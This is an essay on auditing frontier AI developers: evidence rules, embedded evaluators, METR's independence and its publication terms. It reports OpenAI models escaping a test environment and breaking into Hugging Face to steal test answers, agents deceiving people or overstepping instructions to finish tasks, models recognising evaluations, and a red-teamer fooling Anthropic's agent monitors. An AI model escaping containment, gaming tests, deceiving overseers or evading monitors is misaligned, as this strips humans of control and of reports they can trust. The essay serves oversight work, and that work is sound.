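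The auditor has a fairly narrow question to answer. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the promise of independent assessments of "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An auditor could answer yes even if the controls were intended to do too little. The promise also doesn't specify what the auditor may see, what happens if a company refuses a request, or who besides the board committee gets to read the result.

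Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December. They will also aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by 31 January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The Super Intelligence Force, the government body that agreed the dates, has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). A company could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor and then refuse to give it any important documents.

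### An adverse-inference rule for auditors

An auditor that can't legally compel evidence can still decide in advance how missing evidence will affect its conclusion. Arbitrators, who settle disputes privately, usually can't fine anyone for refusing to cooperate. But the International Bar Association's rules on evidence, which they often follow, let them infer that a document would have hurt a party who fails to produce it without a satisfactory explanation. In a 1972 labour case, *UAW v. NLRB*, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. reasoned that a similar inference can be drawn without a subpoena, because a party with helpful evidence can be expected to produce it anyway.

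An auditor could write a rule of this kind into its contract before the work starts. It would have four steps.

1. **Request.** The auditor asks in writing for a particular document, test result or interview, and names the claim it would help to check. Article 91 is a good model, since it makes the Commission state its purpose and exactly what it wants.
2. **Deadline.** The developer has a fixed period to reply, perhaps ten working days, which the auditor can extend for a good reason. The reply must state whether the evidence exists, as well as whether the auditor may have it.
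3. **Reason.** If the developer refuses, it explains why for each item and suggests another way to check the claim. A general appeal to confidentiality is not enough.
4. **Consequence.** The auditor applies the table below and records the refusal beside the claim it affects.

| The developer's reply by the deadline | How the auditor treats the claim |
|---|---|
| Supplies the evidence | Judges it on the evidence |
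| States that the evidence does not exist | Infers no concealment, but gives the claim no credit for a check that nobody made |
| Refuses with a good reason and offers a workable alternative | Judges it on the alternative, and states what that could not show |
| Refuses with a good reason, but no alternative is possible | Marks it unverified and does not rely on it |
| Refuses without a good reason, or does not reply | Infers that the evidence would have weakened it, and counts that against it |

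Requiring developers to state whether the evidence exists addresses the weakness in Dye's model, where a developer hiding bad results can pass for one that has no results. Under this rule, a silent developer is treated as in the last row of the table. To be treated as in the second row, it would have to lie in writing, which is riskier than silence and might break California's law.

Auditors should distinguish, as Rule 37(e) does, between evidence a party lost in order to keep it from the other side and evidence lost without that intent. When Anthropic could not explain why an agent deleted other people's jobs, the missing monitoring record had never been made. An auditor should not infer that the record would have shown an attack, but it should refuse to rely on the claim that the agent meant no harm. It might also reasonably ask Anthropic to start logging. If the next audit found that the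 company still wasn't doing so, an adverse inference would be easier to justify.

The auditor should also limit the inference to the claim it concerns, as the Supreme Court required in the insurers' case. If a developer withholds tests of its biological safeguards, that gives the auditor little reason to doubt its statements about financial controls. The auditor should then check whether the overall conclusion holds without the affected claim. Under this rule, METR would have marked Anthropic's 2025 estimates of effective compute unverified and based its verdict on its other evidence.

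### A developer with a real secret

Suppose a developer claims that its safeguard blocks 98% of requests for help with making a known biological weapon. The auditor asks for the complete test records, including the requests that got through. The developer refuses because a list of requests that defeat the safeguard would be very useful to a terrorist. This is a much better reason to refuse than embarrassment or the cost of finding the records.

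How much the refusal reveals depends on how often developers with good results would also refuse. Say the auditor begins 80% confident that the claim is true, and expects a developer with a false claim to refuse 60% of the time:

| Chance that a developer with a true claim refuses | Auditor's confidence after a refusal |
|---|---|
| 50%, because sharing the records would be dangerous | 77% |
| 10%, because sharing them would be inconvenient | 40% |
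| 2%, because the auditor has offered a safe way to share them | 12% |

The percentages are invented, and no auditor will know the real ones, but they illustrate why an auditor should offer a safe way to check before drawing any conclusion from a refusal. An adverse inference would be unfair in the first row, where a refusal is almost uninformative. In the last row, an honest developer has little reason left to refuse.

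Brundage and colleagues suggest that, to reduce the danger of sharing, a developer could show especially sensitive material to a few members of the audit team on its own premises, under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or have an AI system summarise material too sensitive to share directly. A summary is less convincing if the developer chooses the system and writes its instructions. In this case, the auditor could send one biosecurity specialist to read 50 records the auditor had picked at random. The specialist would leave with the number of failures and a judgement of how serious they were, but no copies.

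If the developer says that even this is too dangerous, the auditor needs a way to test that claim. In proceedings that may lead to a fine, the Commission's rules let it require a company to justify each secrecy claim separately and to briefly describe each redaction without revealing the secret. If the company does not comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. An auditor could ask for a similar description of the withheld records, including how many there are, when the developer made them and who has already seen them. If two hundred employees and an outside contractor can open the file, showing it to one vetted specialist probably adds little danger.

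A neutral person can settle harder disputes. The International Bar Association's rules allow arbitrators to appoint an independent expert, bound to confidentiality, who reads a disputed document and reports on whether the objection to producing it is sound, so the arbitrators do not have to see it themselves. An auditor and a developer could agree on such a person in their contract, because a developer that could later veto every candidate could keep any document secret.

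Sometimes no alternative will work, for example because a government has classified the test results and forbidden the developer to show them to anyone without a security clearance. The auditor should then mark the claim unverified, without suggesting that the developer is hiding bad news. A developer that has done nothing wrong may find it harsh to get no credit for a safeguard that might be excellent, but the auditor still doesn't know whether the safeguard works, and the people who would suffer if it failed had no say in the secrecy. A government body with the necessary clearance, such as the UK AI Security Institute, might be able to check the records and tell the auditor whether the 98% figure is right.

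Treating a claim as unverified and drawing an adverse inference will often lead the auditor to the same verdict. An auditor who requires 90% confidence should not accept the claim at 77% or at 40%. The burden of proof is usually reason enough not to accept it, so the auditor doesn't need to accuse anyone. The choice still affects what the auditor writes about the developer and how it approaches the next audit.

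An auditor could abuse the rule by requesting hundreds of documents in the hope of collecting refusals, which is why auditors must name the claim each request would check. Developers could also choose auditors who don't use the rule. That risk is serious while developers pick their own auditors, which the White House accord appears to allow. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and the rule would fit well in such terms. If all six signatories' auditors insisted on it, no company could avoid it by switching to another signatory's auditor.

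The contract would also have to let the auditor report when the developer refuses a request for evidence. In its reviews of Anthropic's reports, METR already lists the non-public evidence it considered and tries to indicate where its conclusions depend on that evidence. Also listing what it asked for and did not get would take very little extra work.

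## Finding evidence the developer did not supply

When a developer can't or won't support a claim, an auditor can mark the claim unverified, but then nobody outside the company knows whether it is true. Looking for other evidence is often better. American judges have several powers to do this but seldom use them. AI auditors look for their own evidence all the time, though they usually need the developer's permission to access it.

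### Judges' powers to investigate

Under Rule 614 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge who calls a witness, such as the repairer in the oven case, must let both lawyers cross-examine that witness. When appointing an expert under Rule 706, the judge may ask the parties to suggest names but can choose someone else. The expert must report any findings to both sides and answer their questions. In most civil cases, the parties pay the expert's fee in shares set by the judge.

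For bigger jobs, a judge can appoint a special master, an outsider who gathers evidence and reports back. In *Ruiz v. Estelle*, a long lawsuit over conditions in Texas prisons, a federal judge gave a special master unlimited access to the prisons and their records, and allowed private interviews with staff and prisoners. In 1982 the Fifth Circuit let the master keep these powers, but ruled that reports based on the master's own observations, without a formal hearing, should not be presumed correct.

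A court takes judicial notice when it accepts an indisputable fact without proof, such as that 1 March 2025 was a Saturday. The strict test for judicial notice applies only to facts about the particular dispute. No federal rule of evidence limits a judge's research into general facts that bear on what the law should be, such as whether violent video games make children aggressive.

Cecil and Willging, researchers at the Federal Judicial Center, surveyed federal trial judges for *Court-Appointed Experts* (1993). Of the 431 judges who replied, only 86 had ever appointed an expert under Rule 706, and about half of those had done it once. Most judges thought such experts could be useful, but held back because they saw an appointment as an extraordinary step, for cases where the parties' own experts had failed to inform the court. They also had trouble finding neutral experts, often realised too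 late that they needed one, and didn't know who would pay when one side was poor. Another reason for caution is that decisions almost always agreed with the appointed expert's advice, so a mistake by that expert could settle the case.

Judges refrain from searching for evidence themselves mainly because there are two parties to do it, and this reason does not apply to an AI auditor.

### Research that nobody contests

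Judges who do their own research can get things wrong without anyone noticing. Larsen, a law professor, found in *Confronting Supreme Court Fact Finding* (2012) that the justices often supported general facts with sources that no brief had mentioned, which the parties learned of when they read the decision. She worried about mistakes, search engines that show different people different results, and unfairness to litigants who never had a chance to reply. In *The Trouble with Amicus Facts* (2014), she examined factual claims that the justices took from outside organisations' briefs and found that some rested on unpublished material or on studies that the organisation itself had paid for.

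In *Sykes v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court considered whether fleeing the police by car counted as a violent felony. The majority cited injury statistics that no trial court had tested. Justice Scalia objected that the majority was accepting the studies on faith, when opposing experts in a trial court could have looked for flaws in the studies' methods.

Judge Richard Posner went further in *Mitchell v. JCG Industries* (2014) and ran an experiment. Workers at a poultry plant wanted pay for the time they spent changing out of and back into protective clothing at lunch. Posner bought the same clothing and filmed three members of the court's staff changing. They took 15 seconds on average to remove it and 95 seconds to put it on, far less than the workers claimed. Posner wrote that the purpose was to satisfy curiosity, not to find facts. Judge Diane Wood, dissenting, was startled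 that an appeals court might settle a factual dispute this way. The workers' lawyers had no chance to question whether changing in a judge's office was comparable to changing at the plant.

Posner's experiment was cheap, direct and probably informative, much like METR's tests of Opus 4.6. An auditor should run such experiments, but someone else needs to check them. The developer usually gets a chance to correct an auditor's draft, but this review has a bias that Larsen's judges did not face. Suppose a draft contains ten mistakes, five that hurt the developer and five that help it. If the developer reports all five that hurt it but only two that help it, the draft becomes more accurate, but the three remaining mistakes all favour the developer. Anthropic has corrected answers that had helped it, as it did with training pressure, but an auditor can't count on this. Showing the draft to a critic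 with enough access to check it would reduce the bias.

### Tests, public evidence and deeper access

Auditors can gather some evidence with almost no help from the developer. Anyone can download and test DeepSeek's models, or buy ordinary access to a commercial model. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR combined what the four companies told it with its own tests of shared and public models, published research, and the companies' system cards, which describe a model at its release. Evidence from outside the companies helps an auditor notice when their account conflicts with other evidence, but it is scarcest for models that only the developer's staff can use.

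Auditors of closed models may choose their own methods, but the developer still supplies the model. OpenAI describes its outside testing as open-ended work in which teams use their own methods. For GPT-5, this covered subjects such as scheming, cyberattacks and whether the model could help plan laboratory work. The auditors could therefore ask questions OpenAI had not asked.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), when most outside auditors could only send prompts and read answers. An auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to produce a harmful answer, instead of guessing. The auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether an ability it seems to lack is missing or suppressed. Documents about training help explain what the tests find. Apollo Research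 (2026) was still arguing for more rigorous tests that are hard to game. It noted that AI agents choose their own strategies, which makes their behaviour harder to predict or verify.

An auditor can also create evidence that the developer never had. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. In October, METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which a METR employee carried out with someone from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, which discovery would not have revealed because it covers only existing evidence. The exercises also tested the companies' procedures, which matter as much as the models when a company uses agents internally.

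### Investigating an incident

After an incident, an auditor can start from a known event instead of searching for problems in general, as with the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. In its own analysis, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. At least a week passed before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Hugging Face therefore had important evidence before OpenAI knew that its models were involved.

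Apollo Research argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught this incident, because it arose much earlier in development. An investigator has to look at how the company was using the unfinished model.

In late July, METR proposed that independent researchers lead such investigations, or at least review them in depth. As The Decoder describes the proposal, investigators would establish which models took part, what safeguards were running, and whether the agents deceived anyone or would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in the training. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. In a fuller inquiry, they might retrain a model without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR acknowledged that the work could take weeks or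 months.

METR and Redwood Research got considerably less than this when they investigated. OpenAI planned for them to spend two days on its premises, then invited them back twice because the first data was insufficient. The inquiry covered activity from 7 to 13 July and a list of seven questions. The investigators could not run the prototype, the main model involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. That may have been a sensible safety measure, but it prevented the most useful experiment, which was to put the model back in a similar situation and see what it did.

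The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, also relies on manufacturers' engineers, who understand the aircraft best. But the Board can issue subpoenas, controls the wreckage, and does not let the manufacturer take part in writing the analysis.

The investigators in the Hugging Face inquiry also depended on OpenAI in a new way, for analysis of the evidence. They had too many transcripts to read, so they used AI systems to analyse them, and OpenAI paid for the roughly $400,000 in tokens. They relied mostly on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the incident. In one case, the AI analysis did not make clear that an agent's action was plainly malicious and deceptive. METR had no specific evidence that the understatement was intentional. Even so, such an auditor is rather like a judge whose only expert works for the defendant. Human review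 of a random sample of transcripts would help catch such errors, as would a second analysis by another company's model.

### Auditors inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an auditor's employee who works inside a developer with access to its internal systems. The evaluator might notice a problem earlier than an incident investigator, who arrives after the damage. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of such evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Their job would include checking safety commitments, reporting incidents and helping to assess how the company trains its models.

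春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the six METR staff who started in October can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessment team. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early discussions with Hugging Face.

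OpenAI's November agreements are narrower. Apollo Research will study whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. It will look at whether training encourages this, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone reading the models' reasoning could detect it. Transluce will have access to raw chains of thought, many transcripts and selected internal tests, but says this is not comparable to an employee's access. OpenAI has also engaged METR and Goodfire, and says the four assessors will together examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

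| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing, from October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks, from early December 2026 |
| Access | Close to that of the company's own risk assessors | Limited by agreed rules | A handful of models, including at least one internal model, and selected material |
| Subject | Risk assessments, including how much AI speeds up research | Attempts by models to undermine controls | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |

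The developer keeps considerable control in both places. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If they disagree, Transluce can take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will also report what it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. That is most of the information someone would need to apply an adverse-inference rule.

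OpenAI's pilots with Apollo Research and Transluce will end unless OpenAI agrees to continue them. Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027, but it and OpenAI have not settled the details. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents the pilots, plausibly, as fulfilling the White House accord but does not mention Altman's stronger promise. METR's place at Anthropic has no announced end, but no American law requires Anthropic to keep METR there. Texas, by contrast, could not dismiss the special master in its prisons.

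Broad access matters because an outside auditor can request only what it can think of. In early 2026, an auditor would have had little reason to ask whether Anthropic's classifiers covered the platforms its vendors used. An embedded evaluator studying how conversations reached the classifiers might have noticed that some never did, or read a passing remark about the setting that switched the classifiers off. They might also find a test the company ran but left out of its risk report, or learn about a new model before it was announced. Scoped access makes such discoveries much less likely. For example, Transluce's staff can judge the tests OpenAI selects for them but will not find one that OpenAI left out.

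Access to more evidence doesn't necessarily settle the question. In its assessment of research at Anthropic, METR reported that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said of the Anthropic arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving a personal view, thinks the science doesn't yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Cotra points out that there are no settled ways to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. This makes an evaluator's job much harder than that of a special master who counts prisoners per cell.

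### The dispute over METR's independence

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison four days after Amodei's essay drew wide support, and before Anthropic had published its terms. Gyges argued that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic, too small, and unable to do anything that Anthropic can't stop.

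Some of the evidence of METR's closeness to AI companies came from METR itself, which had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at those companies. It also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of the companies' employees. Gyges thinks an accounting firm with similar ties would probably have to withdraw. METR says it tries to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and discloses the rest in its reports.

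Disclosure is a weaker remedy in AI safety audits than in court. A special master with ties that would disqualify a judge may serve only if the parties consent after learning of the ties and the judge approves, so each party can protect itself by refusing. When METR discloses a friendship with someone at Anthropic, the company has no reason to object, and the people who do have a reason are not asked for their consent.

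METR is more independent of AI companies financially than socially. It accepts no money from AI companies, and no donations from frontier companies' employees or at their direction. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Gyges objects that METR takes free tokens worth a great deal, and traces $10 million of its funding to a programme at the research organisation RAND. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, funded that programme. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving expected the money to reach METR, but admits being unable to prove it.

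This chain of connections is a reason for METR to disclose its funding carefully, but nothing in it shows that anyone influenced a verdict. The free tokens are a simpler problem, because METR could pay for them. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. If a large investigation uses $400,000 worth of tokens, METR could buy the tokens for ten such investigations with $4 million, less than 6% of its recent commitments. It would still depend on the companies for access to unreleased models, which it can't buy.

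Gyges's point about size is right if the job is to watch everything, since METR had about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. But a small team can learn a lot from a sample it chooses. The Justice Department's inspector general exposed widespread problems at the FBI by examining 29 applications out of more than 700. Six people with broad access might expose problems at Anthropic that sixty could miss if they saw only what the company picked.

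The objection about power is the hardest to answer. Bank supervisors work for the government, and a bank can't ask them to leave. Anthropic partly met the objection in its October terms by giving up any veto over METR's reports, as Boero reported. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could say so publicly, which would embarrass the company. But METR would lose its best source of evidence, so it too has a reason to avoid a confrontation. A week after the announcement, Aswad (2026) was still asking in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight.

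Legal authority would not solve everything, since bank supervisors have had problems despite having the powers that METR lacks. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to examine its failings. His 2009 report described supervisors who deferred to the banks and colleagues who were afraid to speak up. One person told Beim that the regulatory capture was visible within three weeks of starting the job. Regulators try to limit the problem by moving lead examiners to another bank every few years, and METR could likewise rotate its staff.

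METR itself once asked people not to describe its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as audits, or to think that it was providing meaningful oversight. Gyges is right that METR can't replace a regulator, but the flat "No" goes too far. In November, METR published its view that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold, which Anthropic had no commercial reason to welcome. That is some evidence of independence, though METR also agreed that the risk was low. No case has yet tested whether METR would publish a verdict that would stop a profitable release.

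### How road tests exposed Volkswagen

Even an independent auditor can get a false result if the product behaves differently during the test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did for years. American regulators measured exhaust in a laboratory, where a car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. Software in the cars recognised the laboratory from signs such as steering wheel position, speed, running time and air pressure. It let the emission controls work fully there but weakened them on the road.

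In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published tests of three diesel cars that they had driven on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit, commissioned the work. The two Volkswagens, a Jetta and a Passat, passed the laboratory test, but on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so the roads and the equipment probably did not cause the Volkswagens' high readings.

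The researchers had measured the discrepancy but couldn't explain it. Volkswagen offered technical excuses and recalled nearly 500,000 cars for a software update. California's regulators tested updated cars in 2015 and found that emissions on the road were still too high. They and the federal Environmental Protection Agency then said they would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels without a proper explanation. In September 2015, about 16 months after the researchers published their results, the company admitted that it had installed the software that detected emissions tests.

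Inspecting the laboratory more closely would not have helped, because its measurements were correct. The researchers succeeded because they got cars without going through Volkswagen and drove them as owners do. But only a regulator with the power to keep cars off the market could get the explanation.

### The model under test and the model in use

An AI auditor may simply test the wrong version of a model. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, in a popular ranking based on users' votes, and it came second. When the ranking's operators added the version Meta had released to the public, it came 32nd. A developer could mislead a safety auditor in the same way, deliberately or not.

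Timing can cause a similar mismatch. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside assessors early checkpoints of o3 and the final launch candidates. Supplying both is good practice because an early checkpoint gives the auditor more time, and testing the final candidate shows whether the early results still hold. An auditor who got only the early checkpoint would have to assume that later training changed nothing important.

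The model can also stay the same while the software around it changes. In June 2026, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor complained that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had filters that the company had not disclosed. A tester who doesn't know about a filter will struggle to tell whether a poor answer means that the model lacks the ability or that the filter interfered. If the filter interfered, anyone who steals the weights, or works at the company with the filter switched off, would have a more capable system than the one the tester measured.

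An auditor who wants to know what the public can do with a model should test it with every filter the public faces, but to find out what the model itself can do, the auditor should have the filters removed. Either way, the auditor needs a list of the filters. An auditor can also open an ordinary customer account without telling the developer, submit some of the same prompts, and compare the answers with those from the version the developer supplied. This is close to what the West Virginia researchers did, but it works only for models already on sale.

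### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is closer to what happened at Volkswagen. The main difference is that nobody has to intend it. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to detect laboratory testing, whereas a model can learn what tests look like during training. The problem affects developers as well as auditors. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* explains that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use test results to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards.

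The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Apollo Research and OpenAI have jointly found that awareness of being tested can affect how models behave. The 96% figure doesn't show that suspicion improved this model's behavior, but an auditor can't assume that it had no effect.

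Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspected a test in 96% of the auditor's scenarios, it would misbehave in 4% × 10%, or 0.4%, of them. An auditor who ran 100 scenarios would have a 67% chance of seeing no misbehaviour. If the model suspected a test only 20% of the time in real use, it would misbehave in 80% × 10%, or 8%, of real tasks, which is 20 times the rate in the audit.

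An auditor therefore needs to measure the model's suspicion in ordinary use as well as the 96% figure from tests. If the model in the example were just as suspicious in real use, it would misbehave in 0.4% of real tasks too, and the audit would have given the right answer.

It would also help to report separately the cases in which the model does not suspect a test. In 1,000 scenarios, there would be about 40 such cases, and the model would misbehave in about four of them. The overall rate of 0.4% looks reassuring, but the model would have misbehaved in 10% of the cases where it suspected nothing. Separate reporting works only if the auditor can identify those cases, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its chain of thought, as METR feared Opus 4 had learned to do.

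Auditors could also read records of what a model did in real work, which would be the closest equivalent to a road test. Apollo Research's pilot includes a version of this, since one of its four subjects is how models behave when OpenAI's staff use them. But those records belong to OpenAI, so auditors need its permission to read them, whereas the West Virginia researchers could take a car onto a public road without asking Volkswagen.

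## What the public is allowed to see

An auditor who gets permission to read a developer's records may still need permission to write about them. In court, a judge decides what stays secret, and the side that wants secrecy has to argue for it.

### What a court leaves on file

In the oven case, the court would keep a public file with the complaint, answer, motions, trial exhibits and, usually, a transcript of the testimony. If a judge decided the case without a jury, Rule 52 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure would require the judge to state factual findings and legal conclusions separately. A jury gives no reasons for its verdict, but anyone can read the instructions and evidence it received.

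A reader can therefore usually tell which points the lawyers argued. The manufacturer's answer would not mention the missed deadline, so a law student reading the file ten years later could work out that the manufacturer had a defence it never used. The repairer would be harder to discover, because courts don't record which potential witnesses neither side called. In *Margolin*, the Fourth Circuit's opinion includes even the question that neither side raised, so the next employee with a complaint can find it there.

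Parties can ask a judge to seal documents. In *Kamakana v. City and County of Honolulu* (2006), the Ninth Circuit required compelling reasons, supported by specific facts, for sealing papers attached to a motion that could decide a case. Protecting a trade secret can be a compelling reason, but avoiding embarrassment is not enough on its own. The oven manufacturer might persuade a judge to black out the thermostat's design drawings, but probably not the engineer's email about the fault.

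On appeal, other judges review the decision using the same record as the trial judge, including any sealed exhibits. They can therefore check it against documents kept from the public.

Much of a lawsuit still stays private. The public generally has no right to documents that the parties exchange in discovery but never file, and most civil cases settle, often on confidential terms. Even then, the public court file shows that someone sued and that the case ended.

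### The terms METR has published under

The public sees only the parts of an AI audit that the contract lets the auditor publish. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. By August 2025, it could publish a full report on GPT-5 with some redactions. Sato answered questions about that report on the forum LessWrong and wrote that the redactions covered details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report to OpenAI, and that none of them affected METR's conclusions.

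METR's terms in 2026 varied from one piece of work to the next:

| METR's work | What the developer could do before publication | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report on four companies, May | Redact or anonymise its own non-public information, or withdraw silently; no veto | METR noted redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions |
| Evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Review and approve the post | METR changed none of its conclusions |
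| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, October | Veto the review or redact any part of it | Anthropic redacted nothing |
| Assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic, November | Redact any non-public information; no veto | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

These terms did not improve steadily. METR had more freedom in May than in June or October, because each contract set its own rules.

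The June terms gave OpenAI more power over publication than it used. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff would check only for confidential information, which METR considers reasonable for a developer to do. METR could freely publish any part of the evaluation that relied only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on anything else. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

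That warning was right, even though OpenAI changed nothing important. An unused veto does not harm the published post, but readers cannot know whether an unfavourable one would have been published.

### Silent withdrawal from the Frontier Risk Report

For the Frontier Risk Report, METR asked whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one. They did not have the means to make it robust against a company seriously trying to find it and shut it down. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

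The agents could finish some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but they were much weaker at stealth and strategic judgement. METR wrote in a progress report that the agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions in order to finish hard tasks, or to appear to have finished them. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power. The METR employee who attacked Anthropic's monitoring systems disabled or fooled them with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the attack almost immediately if they had also covered the employee's notes and brainstorming.

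METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report, which didn't need their approval. Until a company had approved any disclosures, it could leave without the public finding out, so it could read METR's conclusions about it before deciding whether to stay.

This option can bias the published audits even if every one of them is accurate. Suppose auditors carry out 20 audits under these terms, and 12 of them find that the developer's risks are well controlled:

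| Audits | Favourable | Unfavourable | Share favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| Published, if half the developers with unfavourable results withdraw | 12 | 4 | 75% |
| Published, if all of them withdraw | 12 | 0 | 100% |

A reader who sees only the published audits can't tell these situations apart. If the auditors had announced all 20 at the start, a reader in the second situation would know that four were missing. If the reader counted those as unfavourable, they would get 60%, the true figure. This assumption can be too harsh. If a developer with a good result had also left, perhaps to save staff time, the reader would count 11 favourable audits out of 20, or 55%. That is still closer to the true figure than the 73% among the 15 published.

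Announcing an audit before it starts is therefore an easy remedy, and medical researchers already register their trials for the same reason. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced their embedded assessments in advance, so people would ask why if Apollo Research published nothing after its four months.

The possibility of withdrawal can influence an auditor even when nobody withdraws. METR acknowledged that needing good working relationships with the companies affected its decisions, including how hard it pushed back on redactions. In some cases it took ordinary care by leaving out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. But it also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, even though the common question would have made those comparisons unusually informative.

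### What METR could publish about Anthropic

METR's November assessment had no silent exit, but it was much more heavily redacted. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees worked on it for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that the team was not unanimous.

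The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. In METR's main analysis, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR's two possible explanations for this lower figure are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

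A figure of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration, so someone with only the benchmark analysis could reasonably remain unsure. METR also based its judgement on evidence it could not publish. Its table of what it could and could not discuss lists the withheld material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That may be the most important finding for anyone planning ahead, and it is among the hardest to check. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating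 Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI), Mowshowitz (2026) regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which leaves readers unable to judge whether METR looked in the right places.

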